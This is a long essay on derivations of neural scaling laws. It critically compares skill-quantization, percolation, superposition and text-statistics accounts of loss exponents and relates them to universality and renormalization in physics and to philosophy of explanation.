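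They tested the mechanism on an artificial task. Each input was a string of bits, some of which told the network which of 500 subtasks to perform. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The researchers made the subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, at different sizes and different times, and the average loss fell smoothly, as the model predicts. For training time, the model predicts an exponent of 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45, because rare subtasks took less time to learn than the theory assumes. The data exponent was also higher than predicted when α was small. These mismatches matter because the researchers had built the task to satisfy the model's assumptions.

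For language, the researchers measured the loss of the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The first six models gave a size exponent of 0.083, and the seventh departed from the trend. Under their theory, the frequency of the kth most common skill should then fall as k^(−1.083). To estimate these frequencies, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would push its weights in similar directions, hoping each group would correspond to a skill. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24.

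Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and consider the result roughly compatible with their theory. The test is very loose. A slope of −1.24 means α = 0.24, and halving the reducible loss then takes 18 times the parameters. With α = 0.083, it takes about 4,200 times. On the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1.

If each prediction needs one skill, an exponent of 0.083 would also imply, strangely, that a network with a million skills lacks the right one for about 30 per cent of its predictions. With an exponent of 0.35, the figure would be below 1 per cent. Leaving out the irreducible loss therefore changes what the theory implies about the network, as well as the fit.

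The researchers found that the loss on most tokens improved at several different model sizes instead of dropping once, which they interpret as a sign that most predictions draw on several skills. They concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth, and that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

### Power law in, power law out

Michaud and Maloney both assume a power law in the data and derive one in the loss. Their calculations use the same sum, over skills in Michaud's case and over eigenvalues in Maloney's. A critic can object that this only replaces the question of why the loss follows a power law with the question of why the text does. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, describe the view that power laws are inherited from data as mainstream, so the objection applies to much of the field.

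These derivations still have value despite the objection, since explaining one regularity by another is often progress. They also commit the theorist to further claims, such as a relation between the size and data exponents or a point at which the curve will level off. But the explanation is only as strong as the evidence for the power law in the data. Without an independent measurement of the skill frequencies, one can always choose frequencies that produce the observed exponent. The random walks of Barkeshli and colleagues weaken the explanation further, because they produced the curve without containing a power law.

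One response is to derive the power law from a weaker assumption. In the model of *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), training gets stuck at barriers whose heights follow an exponential distribution, so high barriers are rare. If the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, the waiting times follow a power law. The power law is then derived rather than assumed, but someone still has to show that the barriers in a real network have that distribution.

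### Where the structure in the data might come from

Brill (2024) addresses the objection in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*. He points out that earlier theories do not explain why data from such different fields should all have power-law structure, and he turns to percolation theory for an explanation, which physicists use to study how random connections form clusters.

Brill models the possible inputs as points on a grid. He joins two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right answer for both, and treats the joins as random, with probability p. Each cluster of joined points is a subtask. If p is small, all the clusters are small. Above a critical value of p, a single cluster spans the grid. In a grid with 100 dimensions, each point has 200 neighbours and the critical value is about 1 in 199.

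At the critical value, the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−5/2) in any grid with at least six dimensions. This power law follows from random joining and doesn't have to be assumed. The probability that a randomly chosen point belongs to a cluster of size s or larger is then proportional to s^(−1/2). Brill takes a cluster's rank k to be proportional to this probability, so its size is proportional to k^(−2). This is the quantization model with α = 1, so the size exponent should be 1 and the data exponent 1/2.

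The ranking step needs more scrutiny. If one counts the clusters of size s or larger, instead of the points in them, the count is proportional to s^(−3/2), so the kth largest cluster has a size proportional to k^(−2/3). These sizes fall too slowly for the sum in the quantization model to converge, so the result depends on how one samples the clusters.

Brill's picture is attractive because it connects two theories. At or below the critical value, the data consist of many separate subtasks, as Michaud and colleagues assume. Well above it, one giant cluster dominates and the problem becomes fitting a function on a single surface, as Sharma and Kaplan assume.

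To test the scaling formulas, Brill simulated clusters at the critical value and predicted the values of points on them from the nearest known points. Across 50 random repetitions, the losses matched the theory well. But the predictor was not a neural network, the data were generated from the theory's own model, and each cluster needed a fitted factor to convert training points into the theory's units.

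Brill's theory matches language models less well. It predicts a data exponent of 0.5, while fits to Hoffmann's runs give 0.28 or 0.37. It predicts a size exponent of 1, against a fitted value of about 0.35, although Brill notes that the prediction would be 0.387 if a network's effective capacity grew with its width instead of its number of parameters. He interprets the gap in the data exponent as room for improvement, since his exponents are theoretical optima. That may be right, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a measured exponent below the predicted one then counts against the network.

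The remaining difficulty is that Brill treats p as a free parameter and acknowledges that no mechanism drives data towards the critical value. He suggests that p is near this value because people choose datasets that are worth learning. If p is far too low, the data are almost random and can only be memorised, and if it is far too high, everything depends on everything else. This is plausible, but it means assuming that p happens to be near its critical value instead of assuming a power law, and p would have to be measured in real text to show that this is an improvement.

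### Superposition

A derivation can also attribute the law to the network. A language model stores the meaning of each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. It can represent a feature, such as "this is a plural noun", as a direction in the space of all such lists. At most m directions in this space can be at right angles to each other, but models represent far more than m features. The directions therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition, and each feature interferes slightly with the others.

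Two directions chosen at random in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If the loss from interference is proportional to this overlap, doubling the width m halves that loss. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) report that superposition produces a power law in model size for a wide range of data structures (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*). Of the derivations, this one most clearly avoids the objection about power laws in the data, because its power law comes from the geometry of directions crowded into m dimensions.

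Comparing this result with ordinary scaling fits requires converting width, m, into the number of parameters, N. Liu and Gore combine the width result with a separate argument that another part of the loss falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. A standard language model has about 12m²ℓ parameters, and at the best shape m and ℓ grow in proportion, so N grows as m³ and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). A third argument, about training time, also gives a data exponent of 1/3. Both exponents are close to the 0.35 and 0.37 in the re-fit of Hoffmann's runs, and neither was chosen to match.

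The direct evidence for the width law is more limited. For the Pythia models, Liu and Gore estimated the loss each model would reach after unlimited training, then fitted three numbers to the estimates for the six largest models. They acknowledge that the range of sizes is too small for a firm conclusion. Hoffmann's runs cover a wider range and agree better with the law, though the fit fixes the exponents in advance and leaves out runs with little data.

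### What several derivations of one curve show

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three distinct explanations of resolution-limited scaling, and the number has grown since.

| Derivation | Main assumption | Power law assumed in the data? | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan; Bahri and colleagues | Smooth function on a d-dimensional surface | No | About 4/d | About 4/d |
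| Maloney and colleagues | Spectrum proportional to k^(−(1+α)) | Yes | α | α |
| Michaud and colleagues | Skill frequencies proportional to k^(−(α+1)) | Yes | α | α/(1+α) |
| Brill | Random clusters near the critical value | No | 1, for effective capacity | 1/2 |
| Liu and Gore | More features than dimensions | No | 1/3, at the best shape | 1/3, by a separate argument |

Cartwright's objection about rival derivations applies to the scaling curve. If several incompatible accounts all yield the curve, the fact that an account yields it is no evidence that the account is true. One would expect a size exponent of 0.35 from a surface with 11 dimensions, from a spectrum proportional to k^(−1.35), or from skills used with frequency proportional to k^(−1.35). Fitting the curve cannot show which of these, if any, is responsible.

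*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a size exponent of about 1 and a data exponent of about 0.54 for MIST, a family of chemistry models. The paper attributes the first to variance-limited scaling and uses the second to infer that the data lie on a surface with at least 7.4 dimensions. But Brill derives exponents of 1 and 0.5 from random clusters, and the quantization model gives the same pair when α = 1. The reported exponents therefore fit an account based on one smooth surface about as well as one based on many separate subtasks.

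Some of these explanations are compatible. Bahri and colleagues derive the spectrum from the surface, so those two belong to one account. If Brill's work holds up, skills and surfaces would also be two cases of one model.

Other conflicts are harder to resolve. The exponents should change with the data if they come from the data, but mostly should not if they come from superposition. Experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues with text and random walks support the data explanation, as do those by Bahri and colleagues with altered images, though all of these networks were small compared with modern language models. Liu and Gore suggest that each kind of theory is right in a different regime. In their account, the exponents depend on the data early in training, when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens, and settle at fixed values later, when its predictions become confident.

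This could be true, but testing it requires a way to tell which regime a network is in before measuring its exponent. Otherwise, theorists can assign each network to whichever regime matches the result. Liu and Gore list what conditions separate the regimes as an open question, and *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) describes it as unclear how several of the earlier theories apply to large language models.

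This casts doubt on the descriptions theorists substitute for real text and networks, but not on the training rule, which is the same in every case. So far each description has done best on data made to fit it, from random teacher networks, artificial subtasks or simulated clusters. Matching one more power law would not make it more credible. Sharma and Kaplan could set the dimension in their artificial tasks, and Michaud and colleagues could set the frequencies of the skills in theirs, and then check whether the exponent changed as predicted. Nobody can set such a property for human language, so a theorist has to measure it in the text and predict the exponent before looking at the loss.

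## Testing a derivation: exponents predicted from the statistics of text

In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart measured two properties of a text and combined them in a short formula to predict a scaling exponent. They then compared the prediction with the exponent they got by training networks on that text. The formula has no adjustable parameters and the networks were ordinary ones, so this is a good case for judging whether a derivation explains a scaling law.

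### The prediction horizon

The n-gram loss, L_n, is a language model's loss when it predicts a token from the n preceding tokens. The usual test loss is the average of L_n over every n up to the model's maximum context length, T. No model can achieve an L_n below the conditional entropy, H_n, which is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even when its true probabilities given the previous n tokens are known. H_n is a property of the text, and it never rises as n grows because extra context cannot make the next token harder to predict on average.

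More training text can lower the loss by teaching the network to use tokens further back or to make better use of nearer ones. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that the first effect determines how fast the loss falls. They call the furthest useful distance the prediction horizon, n*(P), where P is the number of tokens in the training text.

The horizon depends on P because distant tokens are only weakly correlated, and weak correlations are hard to detect in a small sample. Suppose that "doctor" is one token in 10,000 and "hospital" one in 5,000. If the two words were unrelated, "hospital" would appear exactly ten tokens after "doctor" at one position in 50 million. If it does so at one position in 5 million, the difference, 1.8 × 10^(−7), measures their correlation at distance ten. The covariance matrix C(n) contains these differences for every pair of tokens at distance n, and its largest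 singular value, ‖C(n)‖, measures the strength of the strongest pattern among them.

Any real text gives only an estimate of each entry. The errors shrink as P^(−1/2), as they do in an opinion poll, where a hundred times as many respondents cut the error to a tenth. The strongest pattern at distance n therefore stands out only if

‖C(n)‖ > c·P^(−1/2)

where c is a constant. In the texts that Cagnetta and colleagues measured, ‖C(n)‖ falls roughly as n^(−β). (Hoffmann and colleagues use β for the data exponent, which here is α.) Distance n then becomes visible once P exceeds a threshold proportional to n^(2β), so

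n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

With β = 0.88, ten times the text extends the horizon 3.7-fold.

The other ingredient is how much a longer horizon helps. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the conditional entropy falls towards a limit H∞ as a power law:

H_n − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

If the network predicts about as well as possible within its horizon, its loss is close to the entropy at the horizon. Replacing n with n*(P) gives

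L(P) − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The data exponent α is therefore γ/(2β). It is small if distant context adds little (a small γ) or if correlations fade quickly (a large β).

This result requires the network to learn quickly once a pattern becomes visible. Suppose that the error left over at distance n falls as (n^(2β)/P)^δ after the amount of text passes the threshold, where δ depends on the network. Summing these errors over all distances within the horizon gives a total that falls as P^(−α), where α is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). The statistics of the text therefore fix the exponent only for networks that learn fast enough to make δ larger than γ/(2β).

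### Hilberg's hypothesis

The assumption about entropy is older than language models. Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of printed English by asking people to guess the next letter of a passage. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's graph on logarithmic axes in 1990, saw a dozen points lying close to a straight line, and conjectured that the entropy of a block of n characters grows as √n. The uncertainty about the next character is the rate at which this entropy grows, so it would fall as 1/√n. Hilberg's conjecture therefore implies γ = 1/2 and H∞ = 0, which would make the next character almost perfectly predictable given enough context.

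Shannon thought the curve levelled off at about 100 characters. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) calls Hilberg's evidence meagre because Shannon's data stopped at contexts of 100 letters. It also notes that researchers generally suppose the limit is above zero. A weaker version of the hypothesis keeps the power law but allows a positive limit. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* adopts this version but offers no clear way to verify it for language as a whole. Cagnetta and colleagues also use this version and estimate γ from the text.

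*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) extended Shannon's experiment to contexts a hundred times longer, measuring how well four language models predicted text as the context grew. On web pages the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, although much more slowly than the trend at short contexts would suggest. On poetry it seemed to level off. A single exponent measured over a few words is therefore unlikely to hold over a few thousand. However, the researchers trained one of the models themselves, and it learned in the order that the horizon argument requires, soon reaching nearly its final loss for short contexts and improving much more slowly for long ones.

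### The predicted exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured β by counting pairs of tokens at distances from 1 to 200 in TinyStories and from 1 to 32 in WikiText. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law at short distances and another at longer ones. They estimated γ from the losses of trained networks.

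To measure α, they trained a separate network on each amount of text and tuned the learning rate, the number of passes through the text and other settings each time. Most networks had about 98 million parameters. To make sure that only the amount of text limited the loss, they checked that larger networks did no better. They fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes to the lowest loss at each amount of text, starting from the smallest amounts.

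| Quantity | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured data exponent, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured data exponent, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured data exponent, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | not available |

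On WikiText, the measured exponent agreed with the prediction in every fit, from five points to all eight. On TinyStories, the researchers report agreement for fits of up to ten points. This is impressive because published data exponents for language run from about 0.1 to 0.4, and the two measurements could have given a value in the wrong part of that range or outside it.

But the WikiText test is less strict than it looks, because the predicted ranges show one standard error while the measured ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. Doubling the predicted range for WikiText to match gives 0.09 to 0.19, which includes almost all the exponents measured on either text. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the prediction comes from β. The measured exponents for the two texts differ in the predicted direction, but with only two texts that could easily happen by chance.

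The treatment of the irreducible loss is a more serious problem. The formula describes the loss above H∞, whereas the measured exponents are slopes of the whole loss, as in the fits of Kaplan and colleagues. The description of the fits for γ includes no subtraction of H∞ either. The comparison is still fair, because if the loss equals the entropy at the horizon, the slope of the loss against P is the slope of the entropy against n divided by 2β, whatever the value of H∞. But the missing subtraction affects what the exponents mean. Suppose the entropy of a text is 1 + 3n^(−0.5) nats. It falls from 4 nats at n = 1 to 1.75 at n = 16, which is a slope of 0.30 on logarithmic axes. With β = 0.88, a researcher would predict a slope of 0.17 for the whole loss and probably find something close to it, but the exponent of the loss above H∞ would be 0.28.

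On TinyStories, the midpoint of the measured range falls from 0.186 with 5 points to 0.162 with 12. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the decline to slow as the horizon approaches the network's maximum context length, but an unsubtracted constant would flatten the curve in the same way.

### Many learning curves on one line

The exponent depends only on the ratio of γ to β, so a wrong pair of values could still give the right answer. The theory has another consequence that depends on each of them separately. The n-gram losses for different n start to fall at different amounts of text and approach different limits. If the theory is right, they are all the same curve drawn at different scales:

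L_n(P) = n^(−γ)·ℓ(P/n^(2β))

where ℓ is one function for all n. On TinyStories, for example, the curve for 16 tokens of context should be the curve for 4 tokens, moved to 11.5 times as much text and divided by 1.57. Physicists call a test like this a scaling collapse.

Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the curves, which then fell on nearly one line for both texts. On TinyStories, the match became visibly worse when β was outside its margin of error or γ was outside the range 0.31 to 0.34. On WikiText, the range for γ was 0.23 to 0.30. The match is better evidence for the mechanism than the exponent alone because γ and β were not chosen to make the curves coincide, though the researchers judged the match by eye.

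The exception was a Llama-style network trained on TinyStories. Its curves fit best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the 0.88 counted from the text. The researchers leave this mismatch for future work and note that the network's overall data exponent still agrees with their prediction. That agreement is not very reassuring, since β is supposed to be a property of the text and so should not change with the network. Using 0.65 in the formula would give a data exponent of 0.25, which is too high.

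They also tested the assumption of fast learning. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the remaining error fell faster than P^(−0.185) in the part of each curve where the text was at least ten times larger than the threshold. They ran this test with one network design on one text.

### Whether the prediction is circular

The obvious objection is that the theory predicts the losses of trained networks from γ, which itself comes from the losses of trained networks. Cagnetta and colleagues could not avoid this by counting n-grams, because their vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 4 × 10^62 contexts of 16 tokens, and any text contains only a tiny fraction of them. Instead, they trained networks on more and more text until the n-gram losses for small n stopped changing, and used these losses as estimates of the entropy.

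The researchers get γ by fixing the amount of text and varying the context, and α by varying the amount of text. Deriving one slope from the other also requires the argument about horizons and the value of β, which involves no network. The procedure therefore doesn't assume its answer.

A weaker form of the complaint is that the estimate of γ might reflect how transformers learn instead of how predictable the text is. To test this, the researchers repeated the TinyStories measurement with two versions of GPT-2, Llama, Mamba (a network that is not a transformer) and infini-gram, which looks up how often sequences occur in the training text and has no trained weights. The limiting curves agreed. The agreement with infini-gram matters most because infini-gram shares no training algorithm with the others. For WikiText, they checked only two versions of GPT-2 and estimated γ from just the first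 three points of the curve.

Models that agree could still all overestimate the entropy, because each model's loss is an upper bound on it and they could all miss the same structure. Earlier work on Hilberg's hypothesis had the same difficulty. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) gives a way to compute an upper bound on an exponent in the hypothesis, but not a lower bound.

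Scheibner and colleagues also found that their four models disagreed considerably for contexts shorter than 100 characters, or 20 to 25 tokens, which includes the whole range that Cagnetta and colleagues used for γ. Cagnetta and colleagues reply that those models were trained on other text, so there was no reason to expect their losses to converge on the entropy of the test text. This seems right, but it means that anyone who wants γ for a new text has to train a good network on a large amount of it, which is not much less work than measuring part of the scaling law directly.

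### One power law traced to two others

The other main objection is that γ and β are themselves exponents of fitted power laws. The derivation therefore derives one phenomenological law, for loss against data, from two others, for entropy and correlation against distance. Nakaishi (2026), in *SNLP2026 中石 発表スライド(Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language)*, slides for a Japanese study group, praises the paper but concludes that it remains a mystery why language models learn a structure as soon as its correlations are visible and why the statistics of language follow power laws.

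Derivations that assume a power law in the data face the same objection, and the answer again depends on whether the new laws add information that the old one lacked. The two new laws here do, because they describe the text and so would hold even if nobody had trained a network. Unlike a scaling fit alone, they also predict that the data exponent would rise if correlations in a text faded more slowly while its entropy curve stayed the same.

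It is still a limited explanation in Cartwright's terms. The derived formula holds to the extent that text follows the two fitted laws, and WikiText needs a second power law for correlations beyond about 32 tokens. Scheibner and colleagues found that the information shared by two characters in a web corpus falls only as d^(−0.12) over long distances d. When correlations are weak, shared information is roughly proportional to their square, so this corresponds to a β of about 0.06. They measured characters in a different text, but the formula would give a completely different result if β changed from 0.9 to anything like 0.06.

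Other researchers are trying to derive the statistics of text themselves. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, studies grammars in which each symbol splits into two others according to randomly weighted rules, as a sentence splits into a noun phrase and a verb phrase. He derives two well-known power laws of language from a typical grammar of this kind. One is Zipf's law, that the kth most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, and the other is Heaps' law, that the number of different words grows roughly as the square root of a text's length. With some further assumptions, he also accounts for how the entropy of the next token falls as context grows. If this holds up, the entropy law would be a consequence of grammatical structure. De Giuli still has to estimate the model's parameters from measurements of real languages, so his derivation also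 depends on data.

The phrase "natural language" in the title is also loose, since language models wrote TinyStories. The evidence for human writing therefore comes entirely from WikiText, where the measurements are weaker. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) reports that entropy exponents, defined somewhat differently, are fairly stable across human texts but increase steadily in GPT-written text as the models get larger. The derivation should still work for any text with the right statistics.

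### Where the derivation should fail

Cagnetta and colleagues state that their formula covers only the data-limited law, where the network is large enough and trained for long enough that only the amount of text limits its performance. It gives no exponent for model size or compute. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, study model size with a much simpler predictor, which uses only the previous token and represents it with a limited number of random features. They derive how the excess loss depends on the number of features, the vocabulary size and the exponent in Zipf's law, and report a close match with two collections of real text. The two theories do not yet connect, because a predictor limited to one token cannot extend its horizon.

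The formula should also fail for shallow networks and for kernel methods, which combine fixed features instead of learning new ones. Cagnetta and colleagues expect these to learn too slowly within the horizon, because the number of possible contexts grows so fast with context length. In that case δ would be the smaller exponent, and the statistics of the text would no longer determine the rate of learning. The formula could fail in the opposite direction too. On artificial languages with a simple hierarchy, Cagnetta and colleagues had earlier found that convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, can learn from less text than the correlation argument seems to require, so the threshold is not a strict limit for every kind of network.

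The horizons in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, a few sentences at most. Current models accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. If the horizon were 30 tokens for the largest text used and β stayed at 0.88, reaching 100,000 tokens would take about 1.6 million times as much text. Nobody knows whether the fast-learning assumption or the two power laws hold over such a range.

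Two texts are also a small sample, and a law that fits some kinds of text can fit others much less well. *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training* (2026) uses Wikipedia text, shuffled to different degrees, to fit a law relating how fast a network's weights grow during training to a measure of how predictable the text is. The law also worked for ordinary web pages, but its error on computer code was about six times as large. Code is highly repetitive, and developers train language models on a lot of it.

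### A rival exponent of one third

Liu and Gore attribute the exponent to the softmax, the function that turns a network's final scores into probabilities, rather than to the text. In their account, the softmax slows further progress once the network's predictions become confident, whatever the text is about. Their value of 1/3 for data comes from a law for training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and it carries over to data when a network goes through its text only once. They fitted the training curves of four Pythia models with the exponent left free and got values from 0.31 to 0.37. They assign the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 that follow from language statistics to the early regime of training.

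The two results may conflict less than this suggests. Liu and Gore fit an irreducible loss, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues measure the slope of the whole loss, which is always smaller than the slope of the reducible part if the irreducible loss is positive. The experiments also differ, because Cagnetta and colleagues train their networks on the same text many times, typically between 8 and 20, which separates the amount of text from the number of steps. Liu and Gore think that steps matter more than new text and that reusing text could lower the loss further. An experiment that varied the amount of text and the number of steps independently, and fitted the irreducible loss in every case, would help considerably in deciding between the two results. Cagnetta and colleagues have published their code, so another team could also refit their curves with an irreducible loss included. If the exponents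 for TinyStories and WikiText then both moved to about 1/3, the apparent effect of the text would be largely due to different irreducible losses.

### Tests for any derivation

Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to make quantitative claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check, and to be explicit about what it cannot describe. The work on text statistics suggests how to apply these standards to a derived exponent.

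The inputs to a derivation should come from somewhere other than the scaling curve it predicts. Maloney and colleagues' spectrum does not meet this test, because they chose it to produce the familiar curve. Counting pairs of tokens does meet it, because it involves no network. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate γ from networks, and Sharma and Kaplan estimate the dimension of the data the same way. Such estimates are acceptable if different kinds of network give the same value.

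The derivation should then predict a number that could easily have been wrong. Predicting a lower bound, as Sharma and Kaplan's formula does, is a weaker test than predicting a value, and a value with a wide margin of error is a weaker test than a precise one. Predicting how the exponent changes from one text to another is a stronger test than matching a single exponent, which several theories can usually do.

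Besides the exponent, a good derivation should predict something that its inventors did not use to build it. The horizon theory predicts the collapse of the n-gram curves, and the quantization model predicts the abrupt learning of separate skills, which Michaud and colleagues saw clearly only in their artificial task. Testing a second prediction can reveal a problem that does not show in the exponent, as happened with the Llama curves.

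Finally, the theorist should say in advance where the derivation stops working. Otherwise anyone can dismiss a contrary result as belonging to another regime. Cagnetta and colleagues name kernel methods and shallow networks as cases where it fails, which researchers could test by training some on TinyStories and checking whether their data exponents fall below 0.185. They could also alter the text, either by shuffling it beyond a chosen distance or by generating stories with models of different sizes, then measure γ and β again and write down the new predicted exponent before looking at the scaling curve.

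## Checking how much depends on the details of the network

Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the exponent describing how fast the loss on children's stories would fall, using only one fact about the network, that it learns quickly enough. Leaving out the number of layers, the learning rate and everything else is reasonable only if changing them would not change the exponent. Physicists faced the same problem with fluids and magnets, and worked out which details matter. They call it universality when systems that differ in detail behave alike on a large scale.

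### Fluids near their critical points

If we heat water in a strong sealed vessel, the liquid expands and the vapour above it gets denser. At 647 kelvin, the critical temperature of water, the two become indistinguishable. For carbon dioxide this happens at 304 kelvin. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference in density between liquid and vapour follows a power law:

Ψ = B·ε^b

Here Ψ is the difference in density, and ε = (T_c − T)/T measures how far the fluid is from its critical temperature. The constant B depends on the fluid, but the exponent b does not. Magnets obey the same formula, with Ψ as the strength of the magnetisation. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, lists these values:

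| System | Exponent b | Share of Ψ left when ε falls to an eighth |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide and xenon, liquid and vapour | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Superfluid helium-4 | 0.359 | 0.47 |
| Model magnet in three dimensions | 0.315 | 0.52 |
| Model magnet in two dimensions | 0.125 | 0.77 |
| Theory that ignores fluctuations | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers (1977), in *Critical‐point universality and fluids*, recall that Pierre Curie noticed in 1895 how much his curves for nickel, a magnet, looked like those for carbon dioxide, a fluid. Their Physics Today article rescales measurements of two kinds of helium, xenon, carbon dioxide and water so that they fall on a single curve. Two of the quantities used in the rescaling still have to be measured for each fluid.

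Nearly equal exponents can have different origins. In the table, Batterman puts superfluid helium in the same class as ordinary fluids because their exponents agree within experimental error. But the order in superfluid helium has a different symmetry, and physicists now assign it to another class, with an exponent of about 0.35, compared with about 0.33 for ordinary fluids.

### How renormalization removes the details

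Near the critical temperature, the fluid contains droplets of liquid with bubbles of vapour inside them, which contain smaller droplets, and so on down to the size of molecules. No size between the molecules and the largest droplets is special, so the fluid looks much the same at different magnifications.

Physicists use this to remove detail in steps, a procedure called renormalization. The model magnet in the table is a grid of arrows, each pointing up or down, in which neighbours tend to point the same way. One can divide 81 arrows into nine blocks of nine and replace each block with one arrow that points the way most of the block's arrows do. One then shrinks the grid back to its old spacing, works out how strongly the new arrows influence each other, and repeats the procedure. Each round changes the formula for the system's energy. Physicists call the terms that grow from round to round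 relevant and those that shrink irrelevant. A formula that no longer changes is a fixed point, and all systems whose formulas approach the same fixed point have the same exponents. Differences between these systems remain only in coefficients such as B. For fluids and magnets, the exponents depend on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order.

Sums of coin tosses and dice rolls are a simpler example. The total of n tosses, scored 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 0.5·√n, and the total of n dice has one of 1.71·√n. After subtracting the average from each score, we can repeatedly add the scores in pairs and divide by √2 to keep the spread constant. Each round halves the excess kurtosis, which measures one kind of departure from a bell curve. In ten rounds it goes from −2 to −0.002 for coins and from −1.27 to −0.001 for dice. The bell curve is the fixed point of this procedure.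 For large n, the spreads of the two totals share the exponent 1/2 and differ only in the coefficients 0.5 and 1.71. This requires the spread of a single score to be finite. Scores with very frequent extreme values approach a different fixed point and have a different exponent.

For the magnet, strictly only an infinite system at its critical point reaches the fixed point. Cartwright would say the exact result is true of an idealisation. But renormalization also describes how formulas change near the fixed point, which gives us reason to expect real fluids close to their critical temperature to behave almost like the idealised system.

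### Irrelevance as an explanation

Batterman distinguishes the question of why a particular rainbow has its bands from the question of why rainbows look alike although their drops differ. Answering the first may require details about the drops in that shower. Answering the second requires explaining why the size and shape of the drops make no difference, which a list of explanations of individual rainbows would not do. Batterman and Rice generalise this in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). They hold that a very simple model explains the behaviour of real systems because we can demonstrate that the details distinguishing it from them are irrelevant, not because it shares some features with them.

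Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, replies that this account may reduce to one that cites common features. The grid of arrows and the fluid have the same number of dimensions and the same kind of symmetry, and Lange thinks this is why one can stand for the other. The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger argues similarly. Batterman answers that naming the shared features does not explain why those features matter and thousands of others do not. He quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who imagined a computer large enough to solve Schrödinger's equation for a whole material. Even if it gave the right exponent, Fisher wrote, we would not understand why the exponent depends on so little.

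Lange and Batterman seem to disagree less than their exchange suggests. Lange can accept that someone had to discover which features matter, and Batterman can accept that the systems share those features. But Batterman is right that discovering them is the hard part. Running a network's training rule is like using Fisher's computer, because it gives an exponent without showing which parts of the recipe produced it.

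Explanation by renormalization does not fit the division between laws that describe and laws that explain. In Cartwright's scheme, theorists use an abstract law to explain a narrower, descriptive one. Renormalization explains the exponent for water by showing that a whole family of possible laws leads to the same exponent, so the explanation does not depend on the exact law for water molecules. Like Cartwright's account, renormalization allows a false model to explain, but it adds a test of when the model's results carry over to real things.

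The test bears on the rival derivations of neural scaling laws. If several incompatible models belonged to the same class, each could give the right exponent, and nobody would have to decide which one is true. But someone would have to demonstrate that they do belong to the same class. Their agreement on the exponent isn't enough, because that is the fact the demonstration would explain.

### The statistics of images

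Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, apply this way of thinking to neural networks. They study generalization in image classification, or how a network trained on labelled pictures can correctly label new ones. They do not study how loss changes with network size, data or compute.

Classical statistical learning theory makes this success puzzling. Its guarantees must hold for any distribution of data, including the worst case, so it suggests that a network with more parameters than training examples will memorise those examples and fail on new ones. Batterman and Woodward think the explanation must include the structure of real images, which the theory leaves out.

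Their main example is the work of Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek in the 1990s, who photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. They measured how much of the variation in brightness occurs at each spatial frequency k, where a high frequency corresponds to fine detail:

S(k) = A/k^(2−η)

Ruderman averaged the pixels in blocks, much as physicists do with the arrows in a model of a magnet, and the distribution of contrast stayed the same for blocks up to 32 pixels wide. When he then turned every grey pixel black or white, the exponent η moved only from 0.19 to 0.20, so doubling the frequency divides the power by about 3.5 in both versions. Randomly reassigning the grey values would have destroyed the pattern, but a reassignment that keeps similar neighbouring pixels similar should preserve it.

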